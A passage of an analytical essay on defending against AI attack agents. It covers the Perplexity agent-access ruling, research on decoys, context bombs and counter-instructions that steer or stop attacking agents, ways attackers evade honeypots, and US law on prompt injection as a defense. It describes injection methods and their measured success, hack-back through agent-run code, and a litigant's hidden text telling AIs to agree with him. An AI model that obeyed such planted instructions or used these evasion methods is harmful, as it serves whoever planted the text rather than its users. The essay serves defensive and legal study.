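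On August 4 the court ruled for Perplexity without deciding whether customers could give an agent permission to enter. It held that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers at all. The customers had done so from their own computers, using an assistant the court called "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favor. They feared that Amazon's reading could make people criminals for using an agent to shop.

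On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

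The ruling concerns only one assistant, one set of facts and the meaning of "access" under two laws, and the judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. They distinguished *Power Ventures* but did not overrule it, so a cease-and-desist letter can still count against a company that enters a website from its own computers, and perhaps against a banned attacker who returns to a model provider under a new name. The result could also differ for an agent that runs entirely on its vendor's servers.

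The ruling also doesn't require a website to admit anyone, and an attacker who uses an agent to guess passwords has no customer's permission to rely on. If the agent is a tool, the person using it is presumably the one accessing the distributor's website, and after the hijacking that may be the attacker. The distributor should still write to the manufacturer. If the manufacturer then allows the access to continue, it will struggle to argue that it didn't intend it.

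### Whether an agent carries its user's permission

Perplexity's supporters base their argument on the customer's right to use his own account. If he may search for a kettle and buy it himself, they see little reason to treat the same purchase as hacking when software clicks the buttons. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute filed a brief supporting Perplexity, as did the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Mozilla. The Knight Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* says the institute had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation of the law. Commenting on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that if websites could easily create legal barriers, people might face serious liability for visiting a site without first researching its rules.

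Amazon replies that its customers can't give away permission that belongs to Amazon. In its petition for a rehearing, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon argued that the August ruling weakened website owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents". It compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon also complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Constantin notes that Meta says Muse can't see users' passwords.

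Prompt injection strengthens Amazon's case. A customer who sends an agent to buy a kettle hasn't agreed to whatever a stranger's hidden text might make it do, but the website receives the customer's requests and the stranger's from the same account. If agents identified themselves, a website could let them browse and still ask the customer to confirm each purchase or change of address. Dishonest agents wouldn't identify themselves, so the website would still need to watch for unusual behavior. Identification would also make it easier for a dominant store to block competitors' agents for commercial reasons, and Goldman expects website operators to claim more power than they need for security.

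For now, Amazon's strongest remaining power may be over its own customers. The Ninth Circuit noted that its ruling did not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service for users. If those terms forbid shopping through an agent, Amazon could close the account of a customer who keeps doing it, though it would then lose that customer's business.

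## Decoys and counter-instructions aimed at attacking agents

A defender who can't cancel an attacker's credentials or close his account still controls much of what the attacking agent reads. In the purchasing-agent case, the distributor has no power over the agent guessing its passwords, but it writes every page the agent sees on its website.

### Why an attacking agent has to read the replies

An attacking agent works in a loop. It takes an action, such as scanning a server, then reads the reply and uses it to choose the next action. It can't skip the reading, because only the reply shows whether a password worked or which software the server runs. An ordinary attack script also reads replies, but it looks for a few expected patterns and ignores the rest. A language model takes in the whole reply, so attackers' own agents are open to prompt injection too.

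A defender can use its replies to an attacking agent to detect, delay, stop or redirect it. A fake password exposes an agent that tries it, and an endless set of folders delays one that searches them. Text on a forbidden subject may make the model refuse to continue, and a convincing copy of a website can draw the agent away from the real one. Some of these measures work only if the agent obeys or reacts to planted text. Others, such as the fake password, work while the agent pursues its own goal using false information.

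### Mantis and *Cloak, Honey, Trap*

In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) presented Mantis, an early system for turning prompt injection against attackers. Mantis adds fake services to a real server, including a file server that accepts anonymous logins and a login page with an obvious database flaw.

Mantis waits until an agent exploits one of these decoys, then replies with a counter-instruction. By then the agent has shown hostile intent, and Pasquini and colleagues found that an agent is easier to steer once it has made some progress. Counter-instructions that looked like the next step of the attack worked better than ones telling it to ignore its earlier instructions. Formatting codes hide the text from a person looking at the screen, but the agent reads the raw reply.

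The passive version of Mantis sends the agent into an endless tree of fake folders. Each listing can contain thousands of names for the model to process, which raises the cost of running the agent. In the purchasing-agent case, the manufacturer would pay that cost. The active version gets the agent to run a program that gives the defender control of the machine the agent runs on. This amounts to hack-back, even if the agent itself enters the command.

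The researchers tested three publicly available attack agents, mainly with the models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The targets were three practice machines that the training site HackTheBox rates "very easy". Without Mantis, the agents broke into the target at least 60 percent of the time in every combination of agent, model and machine. With Mantis, they succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, and Mantis trapped the agent or took over the machine running it in about 95 percent of runs.

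Easy targets made the test harder for Mantis, since an agent that quickly finds the real flaw has less time to fall for a decoy. Some agents bungled an attack on the fake login page, then escaped by moving on to the real, vulnerable service. But the experiment didn't include an attacker who expected decoys, or a person who might notice an agent opening folders for hours. The researchers acknowledge that the active version also achieves little if the attacker runs his agent in a sealed environment.

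*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) proposes a wider range of 15 techniques, grouped into six strategies. Most exploit models' biases, limited memory and the way they split text into tokens, rather than relying on prompt injection. Some hide real assets behind misleading information, while others plant fake credentials to detect language models or trap an agent in a loop. A few get the agent to run the defender's code.

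Ayzenshteyn and colleagues protected all 11 of their test machines. These were also practice targets, so the results don't show how the traps would work in a company network with employees and ordinary software. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) point out in *Rouxii* that the attacking agents also had no explicit means of recognizing a trap.

### Fixed lures against newer models

Newer models are much harder to distract. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (*AgentSnare*, 2026) adapted 13 lures from Mantis and *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, including false reports of flaws, fake private files and direct orders to stop, and planted them in 15 vulnerable web applications. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had three attempts at each application. Attacks succeeded in 29 of the 60 pairings of model and application without the lures and in 29 with them.

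The agents did nothing in response to eight of the 13 lures and spent only one or two actions on each of the others. Six of the lures didn't fit what the agent was investigating at the time. Five failed a quick check, such as looking up a user account that turned out not to exist. The other two failed because the agent had stronger evidence about the real flaw.

Most of the lures in this test sat in web-page comments from the start, whereas Mantis delivers its counter-instruction just after the agent has broken into a decoy, so the test did not evaluate Mantis as designed. Even so, the high success rates of 2024 and 2025 do not reliably predict what a hidden line in the distributor's login page would do now.

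Wang and colleagues had much better results with a decoy that leads the agent to a fake server and grows during the attack. When the agent opens a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model writes one that fits what the agent has already seen. A separate program stores the file, so the agent finds the same contents if it checks again. None of the 60 combinations ended in a break-in to the real application, compared with 19 for Cowrie, a common honeypot whose fake files are written in advance. But the real flaws remained reachable, so the protection lasted only while the agent found the decoy more promising.

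### Context bombs

Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes short planted passages on subjects that make a model, or the service that provides it, refuse to continue. The passages don't have to persuade the agent of anything. Tracebit, which sells decoys, hid each one in a decoy secret in an Amazon cloud account, so that reading it also alerts the defender.

The subject that works best depends on the model. References to sensitive biology stopped the leading Western models, while politically sensitive subjects, written about in Chinese, often stopped Chinese models running on Chinese providers' services. Tracebit largely avoided hacking as a subject, because an agent that reaches the decoy has already shown it will hack. Many passages that worked on their own failed in the middle of an attack, when the agent had already read tens of thousands of tokens. Tracebit therefore screened candidates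 in a small simulation before testing the best ones in full.

The full test used an account with about 300 resources and ten possible attack paths. Tracebit scored 152 runs by two American models (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8) and three Chinese models (Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek 4 Pro and GLM 5.2).

| What the agent achieved | No decoy | Decoy with context bomb |
|---|---|---|
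| Full administrator access | 57% of runs | 5% |
| Administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| At least one attack path | 91% | 15% |

Opus 4.8 gained administrator access in 93 percent of its runs without a decoy and in none of its runs with one. Kimi was the least affected, but the share of its runs that completed any attack path fell from 80 to 22 percent.

These are a vendor's figures for something it now sells, and the samples are small. If Tracebit divided the runs evenly, each model had about 15 per condition, and zero successes in 15 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about one in five. Tracebit compared the context bomb with having no decoy, so some of the effect may come from the decoy itself. Agents in the company's earlier tests did less damage when warned that they might face deception. A third set of runs with an ordinary decoy would have separated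 the effect of the context bomb from that of the decoy.

If the effect is real, context bombs are useful mainly for their speed, because they can stop an attacking agent before anyone reads the alert. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports that in those earlier tests the best models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and decoys gave defenders only about eight minutes' warning.

Schneier objected in *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026) that context bombs work only on agents with guardrails, the safety training and filters that make a model refuse. He expects more attackers to run models without guardrails on their own machines. One of his readers replied that such models might be even easier to subvert, for example by getting them to reveal their own secrets. This is plausible, because removing a model's refusals doesn't make it better at distinguishing its operator's instructions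 from planted ones. But the reply supports using counter-instructions like those in Mantis, not context bombs.

Tracebit hasn't tested any OpenAI model, or models with their guardrails removed. Its results for Chinese models may also depend on who runs them. In its example of a stopped attack, the refusal is an error message from DeepSeek's service, and an attacker running a downloaded copy of the model might never encounter that error.

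### What honeypots for agents can detect

The security company Horizon3 argues in *Hacking the Hackers* that decoys are now better at catching attackers than at distracting them. In the 2026 study it draws on, Prinos, Brush and Denton showed 21 models samples of what an intruder might find, such as file listings and web requests, and asked what they would attack. The models chose the bait 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for 47 human security testers. When a model described something as a trap in its reasoning, it still chose to attack it 73 percent of the time. The bait didn't measurably distract the models from real weaknesses, although it had distracted people.

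The findings in Horizon3's briefing for security executives come from a questionnaire. A model loses nothing by choosing a trap on a questionnaire, while a live agent has a limited budget and can check a clue before relying on it.

Tests with live agents by researchers outside these companies show that the placement of decoys matters. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) built a small records service that leaked a real access key. An agent ignored all the decoys placed elsewhere on the service, took the real key and copied the records in six requests. Ghifiardi also compared three setups in 60 trials with another small model.

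| Setup | Trials in which the agent copied the records | Trials in which the service cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Real key leaks | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| Leak replaced with a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak prevented every theft, so the fake key couldn't reduce theft any further. But when the agent used the key, the service could identify it and revoke its access. In a separate test with a ready-made decoy server, the service refused the attacker's next request within about 0.3 seconds of the attacker starting to log in to the decoy, while a legitimate user completed all 100 requests. Many studies of deception don't test the repair without the decoy, as Ghifiardi did, so they can't show whether a decoy does more than ordinary repairs would. But his models were far weaker than those the best attackers use, and a stronger agent might find another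 flaw after the first one is closed.

Honeypots can also help with attribution. After its break-in, Hugging Face could not tell from thousands of recorded events which model the agents used. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes honeypots designed to collect evidence of an agent's model. In one, an agent has to write a short explanation of a software change before it can get what look like valuable keys. Models differ in their wording, organization and choice of details. By combining these habits with any model name the agent gave, the researchers picked the right model out of 15 about 90 percent of the time. When they told agents to give a false name, the agents' writing still provided useful evidence.

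The same honeypots can identify the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands. For example, some harnesses hide part of a password before the model sees it. If the agent then tries to log in with the altered password, the alteration shows which kind of harness it uses. The researchers identified the correct harness out of four in 92 percent of runs. Neither finding identifies the person behind the agent.

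A company can also set traps inside its own agents. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) adds fake tools and credentials to an agent to detect hijacking. The manufacturer could give its purchasing agent a fake tool for exporting payroll records. The agent has no reason to use that tool when buying parts, so an attempt to use it would be a strong sign of hijacking and might come before the distributor noticed anything.

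### Moving an attacker to a copy

A defender who has detected an agent can send it to a copy of the system instead of blocking it. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had a language model read an application's source code and plan decoys before any attack. If a visitor touches a decoy or attacks a part of the site that the plan marks as risky, a router sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy containing a fake secret.

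This defense reduced Claude Opus 4.8's break-ins to the real application from 26 of 40 tasks to 5. The researchers had developed the defense on these tasks, so they also tested it against ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026. ARTEX broke in on 20 of the 40 tasks without the defense and none with it, although only 31 of the defended runs were valid. On 20 new tasks, the defense reduced ARTEX's break-ins from 15 to none.

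The router typically identified ARTEX after about six requests, in under half a minute. ARTEX's attacks often still worked, but on the copy. ARTEX sometimes also reported a fake secret to its operator as genuine.

Roh and colleagues didn't test blocking the attacker at the same moment, which might have protected the real application equally well. Unlike blocking, the copy may also lead the attacker to waste time and reveal its methods. Their router didn't have to tell visitors apart, because the attacker had its own connection. The agent that probed Perplexity used hundreds of proxies, and a router that recognizes visitors by internet address could have treated each proxy as a new visitor.

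### What honeypots cost and who should run them

A fake password costs almost nothing. In the study by Roh and colleagues, planning decoys for an application typically cost between $2 and $2.40 and took 7 to 16 minutes. But the company also has to maintain the decoy copy of the application and release any customer the router sends there by mistake.

Decoys that respond during an attack cost more. Wang and colleagues ran a small model on one graphics card, and it answered in about 0.16 seconds. They estimate that leading commercial models would cost $0.72 to $3.61 per trapped agent, and as much as $485 an hour for 32 agents at once. An attacker could send many agents to run up the defender's bill, much as Mantis runs up an attacker's.

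Honeypots also need upkeep. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a survey in which 27 percent of the honeypots found online had gone without updates for at least a month. They also show that an attacker who recognizes certain honeypots can disable them or corrupt the information they report. A neglected honeypot may therefore mislead its owner or give an attacker another machine to exploit.

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, want governments and philanthropists to fund public research on honeypots for agents. They recommend that organizations already running honeypots start recording agents' activity, and that funders create incentives for companies to develop commercial products. They argue that attackers can spread an operation across several models and platforms, so no single defender will see enough of it. To combine the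 evidence, they propose an international exchange where model providers, cloud companies and others could share warnings.

The distributor could plant a few fake credentials and send the alerts to whoever already watches its network. Specialists are better placed to run honeypots that keep an attacker busy for hours, because they can maintain the honeypots and compare attacks on many victims.

### How attackers adapt

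The easiest way for attackers to adapt is to tell their agent what a honeypot looks like. Cordeiro and colleagues compared two versions of an attack agent that differed only in their prompts. The ordinary version identified 19 percent of honeypots. The version with a guide to the signs of a honeypot identified 97 percent, and it mistook the real service for a honeypot in only 0.7 percent of cases. The researchers used well-known honeypots with documented signs, so a company's custom decoy should be harder to recognize.

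An attacker can then use those suspicions to decide where to direct his resources. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam et al., 2026) presents an agent that skips suspicious machines and, after breaking into a machine, checks again whether it is real. If attackers work this way, a recognizable honeypot may fail to protect the real server beside it.

An attacking agent that expects deception can still fail because of it. When Wang and colleagues tested their growing decoy against Cordeiro and colleagues' agent, the agent broke into none of the 15 applications, compared with three when there was no defense. It was harder to fool than an unwarned agent using the same model, with 78 percent of its claimed successes resting on fake evidence, compared with 96.5 percent for the unwarned agent.

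Planted text is easier to counter. An attacker who notices that his agents keep stopping can read their logs, filter out the planted passage and start again, as another of Schneier's readers predicted. He can also use one model to explore and another to read what it finds, or switch to a model that refuses different things.

Better training probably won't make attacking agents immune to planted text, just as it hasn't made deployers' agents immune. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that the strongest attacks still succeed against even the most robust models. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that someone can always construct a context in which a forbidden action looks legitimate, and that rules strict enough to prevent this would also block legitimate actions.

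This is only limited comfort for defenders, because the strongest injections come from attackers who revise their text after each failure, while a defender usually has to write his in advance for an agent he has never seen. Tracebit could test against five known models, but the distributor doesn't know which model is guessing its passwords and may get only one chance to stop it.

| Technique | Would it work on an agent that ignores planted instructions? | How an attacker could still get around it |
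|---|---|---|
| Counter-instructions, as in Mantis | No | Filter the replies; run the agent in a sealed environment |
| Context bombs | Perhaps, if reading the text is enough to trigger a refusal or a provider's filter | Use a model without guardrails |
| Fake credentials | Yes | Check where a credential came from before using it |
| Growing decoys | Yes | Keep returning to the real target |
| Moving the attacker to a copy | Yes | Change address; compare the copy with the original |
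| Identifying the model from its writing | Yes | Have a second model rewrite the text |

The distributor would therefore do better with a fake account than with a hidden order to stop. It could leave the account's password where an intruder would look but a customer would not, and block any visitor who uses it. That wouldn't stop an agent that only guesses passwords, so the distributor should also limit failed logins and require a second proof of identity. These ordinary protections work even if the visitor never reads anything planted.

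## Whether misdirecting an attacking agent is lawful

In the United States, a defender can almost certainly feed an attacking agent false data legally, but it is almost certainly illegal to make the agent run code that gives the defender control of its machine. The law is unsettled on most tactics between these two, because a defender who plants text on his own server changes what someone else's software does without clearly entering or damaging the computer it runs on.

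### How scholars apply the CFAA to prompt injection

Most legal writing on prompt injection is about people who manipulate chatbots or hijack agents. In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024), Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar distinguished direct injection, in which a user types an instruction into the model, from indirect injection, in which the user plants it where the model will read it. They concluded that a prosecutor could make a reasonable but uncertain case against either kind.

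Direct injection is hard to judge under *Van Buren* because a ChatGPT user is allowed to type into the input box. He breaks the law only if he uses that access to get into an area that is closed to him, and nobody knows whether the model behind the box is a separate area. Albert and colleagues found language in the ruling to support either answer. If the offense requires entering a closed area, a user who gets a model to reveal its training data may not be liable, because he resembles a thief who stays outside a closed door and fools someone into telling him secrets through it. If obtaining off-limits information is enough, he is liable.

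With indirect injection, it is also unclear who accessed the victim's computer. The person who planted the text never interacts directly with that computer, because an innocent user's software fetches the text. Albert and colleagues thought this made liability less likely, though a court might treat the innocent user as a conduit.

A defender who plants a counter-instruction is also injecting instructions indirectly, so the same arguments apply to him. Khanna points out that an indirect injector doesn't bypass any access control, because he puts the instructions in his own content. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity's shopping assistant also helps the defender. If an agent is a tool and its user is the one who visits the website, then the attacker came to the defender's system rather than the other way around.

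Kilovaty's *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024) takes the stricter view that getting past a model's built-in restrictions is unauthorized access, much like SQL injection. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) calls it a stretch to treat clever prompting as hacking. In UW Tech Policy Lab's *Is tricking a robot hacking?* (2024), Ryan Calo gave an example that supports this narrower view of hacking. A gambler found that pressing an electronic slot machine's buttons in a certain order improved his odds, and a court decided that this wasn't hacking because he had bypassed no security. Even Kilovaty's theory fits context bombs poorly, since they trigger a model's restrictions instead of getting past them.

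Paragraph (a)(5)(A), which covers transmitting harmful code or commands, is the greater danger for a defender because it doesn't require access. Albert and colleagues cite a federal court that defined what it covers as "something that can be sent to a computer to make it do something". A counter-instruction fits that definition. In 2008 another judge suggested a narrower reading, in a case where Boston's transit authority tried to stop students from giving a talk about riding the subway for free. He thought that "information", which the statute lists beside "program", "code" and "command", probably meant something similarly technical. The case settled before he wrote an opinion.

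A defender could also argue that a sentence in plain English is protected speech, but a federal appeals court has denied First Amendment protection to instructions that people were meant to follow mechanically. A hidden line meant only for software seems much like those instructions.

### Five steps from false data to running code

| What the defender's text does | Has he accessed the owner's computer? | Has he damaged it? |
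|---|---|---|
| Gives the agent false data | No | No |
| Makes the agent stop | Probably not | Possibly, if other work stops too |
| Makes it waste its owner's money | Probably not | Possibly, if it ties up the owner's system |
| Makes it reveal its owner's secrets | Disputed | Probably not |
| Makes it run code that gives him control | Almost certainly | Depends on what the code does |

The distributor can fill a decoy system, or honeypot, with invented records and let the agent copy them. Aspen Digital's *So You Want to Hack Back* treats honeypots as permissible if they stay within the defender's own system. The attacker gets worthless files, but the distributor has not altered anything the attacker already had.

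**Stopping the agent.** In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), a homebuilder complained that a union had flooded it with calls and emails. The Sixth Circuit held that a transmission causes damage if it "diminishes a plaintiff's ability to use data or a system". A stopped agent is less useful to its owner, and the distributor meant to stop it. The distributor's best reply is that it only ended the agent's visit to the distributor's own website, which it could also have done by blocking the agent. That reply is persuasive if the owner can restart the agent at once and its other jobs continue, but less so if the text stays in the agent's memory and keeps interfering.

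CISA 2015 permits defensive measures, which may give the distributor a better argument while the act is in force. A brief stop might not count as substantial harm, but permanently disabling the agent would. Britain's Computer Misuse Act has no such permission, and section 3 covers temporary impairment, so even a deliberate pause could be an offense there.

A Mantis-style trap can waste an attacker's money by making the agent process fake folders. Suppose each folder adds 5,000 tokens and the model rereads its whole history at every step. Over 100 steps, it processes 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 25 million tokens, which costs about $76 at $3 per million. A defender would have to trap about 66 such agents to cost their owners a total of $5,000, the usual threshold for a civil suit.

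Extra spending is not itself damage under the CFAA, and the offense based on loss requires unauthorized access. But a trap that occupies an agent for hours also keeps the agent's owner from using it. The distributor could justify the delay while its technicians were closing a hole in the website. Once they had finished, adding to the agent's costs would look like retaliation.

**Revealing secrets.** The *Say Shibboleth* honeypots request written explanations, which is like giving a visitor a form to fill in, and the agent can leave. Planting an order to send back passwords, private files or the operator's instructions is much riskier. A distributor who does this has no right to use the agent's machine, so it can't argue, as a ChatGPT user can, that it merely misused access it already had. It has to argue that it accessed nothing, because the agent read and sent its own files.

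Courts generally don't treat disclosure as damage, but the CFAA isn't the only risk. In *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, Bush and Gray (2026) think courts would probably regard prompt injection as an improper way to obtain a trade secret. A criminal is unlikely to sue, but the manufacturer might if its hijacked agent gave the distributor rival distributors' prices.

**Running code.** A defender can be liable for code he tricks an agent into running, just as a person who emails malware can be liable even though the recipient opens the attachment. Once the active version of Mantis gives the defender control of a machine, he issues any further commands himself. Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis only on isolated machines, citing the legal and ethical complexities of hack-back. *Say Shibboleth*, also by Pasquini and colleagues, says that such techniques are not generally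 applicable because they can count as hack-back. CISA 2015 doesn't permit these techniques.

### Live connections and booby-trapped files

In a 2018 Lawfare article, *Active Cyber Defense and Interpreting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, Falco and Lin proposed a way to affect an attacker's machine without breaking the law. When an attacker enters a honeypot and his tools start sending data back to him, the defender corrupts that data before it leaves. The data does nothing by itself, but it may cause trouble when the attacker analyzes it. Falco and Lin argue that the defender did not "knowingly cause" a transmission, because the attacker pulled the data out and the defender only changed his own computing environment.

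Falco and Lin distinguish the honeypot from a booby-trapped PDF that an attacker steals and opens later. The attacker triggers both traps, but the honeypot works through a connection that he opened and is keeping open, while the program in the PDF may run after the connection has closed. They therefore see the honeypot as the more cautious extension of existing law, though they knew of no court that had considered the argument.

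Aspen Digital considers a stolen file that is booby-trapped to wipe the thief's computer. The victim could argue that the thief moved the file himself and that the victim sent it no commands afterward, but Aspen Digital still thinks the trap is probably illegal.

The live connection shows who started the exchange, but it doesn't give the defender permission to cause damage. If he corrupts data to crash the attacker's software, he intends the crash whether he sends the data over the connection or leaves it in a file to be stolen. The connection matters more because it helps him control who is harmed. He can stop replying to a connected attacker, but he can't recall a stolen file, which may reach a police officer or another victim.

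A counter-instruction usually resembles the honeypot, because the agent asks for a page and the defender replies. It becomes more like the stolen file if the agent saves the text or passes it to other agents. Falco and Lin also say that innocent machines between the attacker and the defender don't matter as long as they relay the corrupted data without analyzing it. This reasoning doesn't apply to a hijacked agent, because its software reads the text and acts on it.

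### Whether sending an agent amounts to consent

Falco and Lin ask whether "enter at your own risk" applies online. If it does, a defender could argue that an attacker who sends an agent to read other people's systems accepts the risk of what the agent finds there.

The argument works for false data, because nobody has promised an intruder the truth. But an attacker who sends an agent into the distributor's website has not given the distributor permission to use the attacker's computer, and the agent has no authority to give it on the attacker's behalf. Counter-instructions also often depend on deception, and Raghavan and colleagues warn that access can count as unauthorized even with permission if someone obtained that permission through deception.

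A broad rule of consent would also protect attackers. The manufacturer sent its purchasing agent to read emails from strangers. If that meant consenting to whatever the emails made the agent do, the person who hijacked it would have the same defense as the distributor. A court could apply the rule only against wrongdoers, but the distributor doesn't know whether the agent's owner is one.

### *Katko v. Briney* and the law of traps

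The strongest objection to consent comes from *Katko v. Briney* (1971). After ten years of break-ins at their empty farmhouse in Iowa, Edward and Bertha Briney tied a shotgun to a bed and wired its trigger to the bedroom door. In July 1967 Marvin Katko entered to steal old bottles and fruit jars, opened the door and lost part of his leg. A jury awarded him $30,000, and the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the award even though he had pleaded guilty to theft.

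The court relied on the rule that a landowner may not use a device to do what he could not lawfully do in person. Applied to computers, this rule would bar the distributor from planting an instruction to delete files that its own engineers had no right to delete, but not from lying to an intruder or telling him to leave.

But *Katko* was about death and serious injury, and the court reasoned that the law values human safety above property. A trap that wastes an agent's time poses no such danger. Iowa's later statute on traps, Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017), likewise covers devices that a person is meant to trigger and that can seriously injure them. *Katko* therefore applies only by analogy, and it would matter most where disabling a computer could hurt someone, for example by interrupting hospital care.

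A trap also goes off regardless of who triggers it. The Iowa court cited a case in which a spring gun killed a policeman who had opened the unlocked door of a shoe repair shop.

### When the visitor is a hijacked agent

The manufacturer never consented to the attack on the distributor, and the hijacker can't consent on its behalf. A planted line that makes the purchasing agent stop would usually help the manufacturer, but the manufacturer might have a complaint if the agent also abandoned a genuine order and production stopped for lack of parts. A context bomb could also lead the model provider to suspend the manufacturer's account if the provider saw text about dangerous biology passing through it.

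The manufacturer and the cloud host would both be victims if the planted text made the agent delete files or give the distributor access to the rented machine. The distributor could say it thought the machine belonged to a criminal, but the CFAA protects criminals' computers too, and the distributor knew that nobody had given it permission.

Even strong supporters of counterhacking accept that it has legal limits. Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, argued in 2012 on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that a company may alter a hacker's code on its own network, and that prosecutors would struggle to convict a victim who followed his stolen data into the attacker's machine. But he wrote that "all bets are off" if the victim damages a third party's machine.

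### When the visitor is a crawler or a shopping agent

A search engine's crawler reads the distributor's login page, and a customer's shopping agent might read it while comparing the prices of bearings. If either encounters a hidden order to stop, the distributor could disappear from some search results or lose a sale. That order would usually do only trivial harm to the crawler's owner, but an order to delete files or reveal passwords could seriously harm an innocent customer.

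The distributor could say it never intended to harm customers, but that would be hard to believe if it had put the line where every visitor's agent would read it. The customer also has a better claim than an attacker, because he had permission to visit and sent his agent for an ordinary purpose.

Some crawlers collect pages to train new models, so the planted text can also end up in training data. Albert and colleagues warn that injections there could have lasting effects on a model and its users. They think someone who planted text knowing that a model would train on it might even be guilty of intentional access, though they doubt a court would accept this.

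### What notice, placement and narrow triggers change

The Brineys had posted "no trespass" signs but no warning about the gun. A warning wouldn't have protected them from liability, because under the rule the court applied, announcing serious harm doesn't give a landowner the right to inflict it. By the same reasoning, a notice on the distributor's website would not legalize an instruction to wipe a visitor's machine. A notice would still help honest operators keep their agents away from the marked pages, and an operator who ignored a clear refusal would find it harder to claim permission. If the distributor gives notice that it uses decoys, it needn't reveal where they are.

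Placement matters more. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a honeypot as having no legitimate use, so that any interaction with it is hostile by definition. This is a reasonable assumption about a fake administrator account behind a login page, but not about a comment on a public catalog page. Like AgentShield, the paper's detector relies on fake tools, with names such as "admin_shell". It raises an alarm if the name appears in a text, and a slightly more confident one if an agent tries to use the tool. Some false alarms are tolerable, but a defender should wait for the attempted use before giving a counter-instruction, since a customer's agent might only be reading an article about honeypots.

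Mantis already waits for an agent to exploit a decoy before it replies. Waiting protects honest visitors, but it weakens the defender's claim that he merely published text on his own website, because setting up a server to send a command to a particular agent at a particular moment looks more like a knowing transmission. Waiting is still worthwhile if the command only tells the agent to stop sending requests to that server, because a defender who causes no damage doesn't need to show that he didn't knowingly transmit the command.

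### What courts have decided

No US court appears to have ruled on a defender's counter-instruction. Bush and Gray describe the two closest cases, neither of which involves someone defending a computer. In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a man representing himself in a Connecticut court hid white text in his motions, telling any AI that read them to agree with him. In August 2026, Judge Walter Spader took away his right to file electronically, in what Bush and Gray believe is the first American decision to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court. The ruling relied on a litigant's duty of good faith, which a company doesn't owe to an intruder. In *OpenEvidence v. Doximity*, filed in 2025, one company accuses another of using prompt injection to extract its trade secrets.

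Congress could change the law before a court interprets it. Khanna wants the CFAA to cover anyone who compels an authorized system to act outside its user's aims, so that people who hijack agents can't use the gap in *Van Buren* to avoid liability. Without an exception for defenders, that wording could also make it a crime to plant text telling an attacking agent to stop.

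## Taking down attackers' infrastructure through the courts

A company that cannot legally break into an attacker's server can ask a court to order the server disconnected. The CFAA does not prevent this, because the companies that supply the server and its web address carry out the order themselves. Microsoft has used this method for more than a decade, mostly against malware and phishing. In December 2024 it used it against people reselling stolen access to AI models.

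### Getting an order without warning the attacker

Malware on an infected machine usually gets its instructions from a control server, which it often finds by domain name. The plaintiff's investigators therefore begin by listing the attacker's domains and servers and the companies that supply them. *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* (Hogan-Burney and Ramsey, 2023) explains that this takes time because a takedown based on a partial list may achieve little. An attacker who keeps one working control server can use it to direct the malware to new ones. Hogan-Burney was a manager at Microsoft, and Ramsey is an outside lawyer who specializes in cybercrime cases.

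The complaint usually includes a CFAA claim, since a few weeks of investigators' time can cost more than the Act's $5,000 threshold. Trademark law applies if the criminals use the company's name, for example on a fake login page. Trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone's movable property, can cover unauthorized use of the company's computers. RICO, the federal racketeering law, lets the company sue people with different roles as a single enterprise. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes how the company used RICO in June 2026 to bring one case over two malware programs, Amadey and StealC, because their separate developers relied on the same infrastructure.

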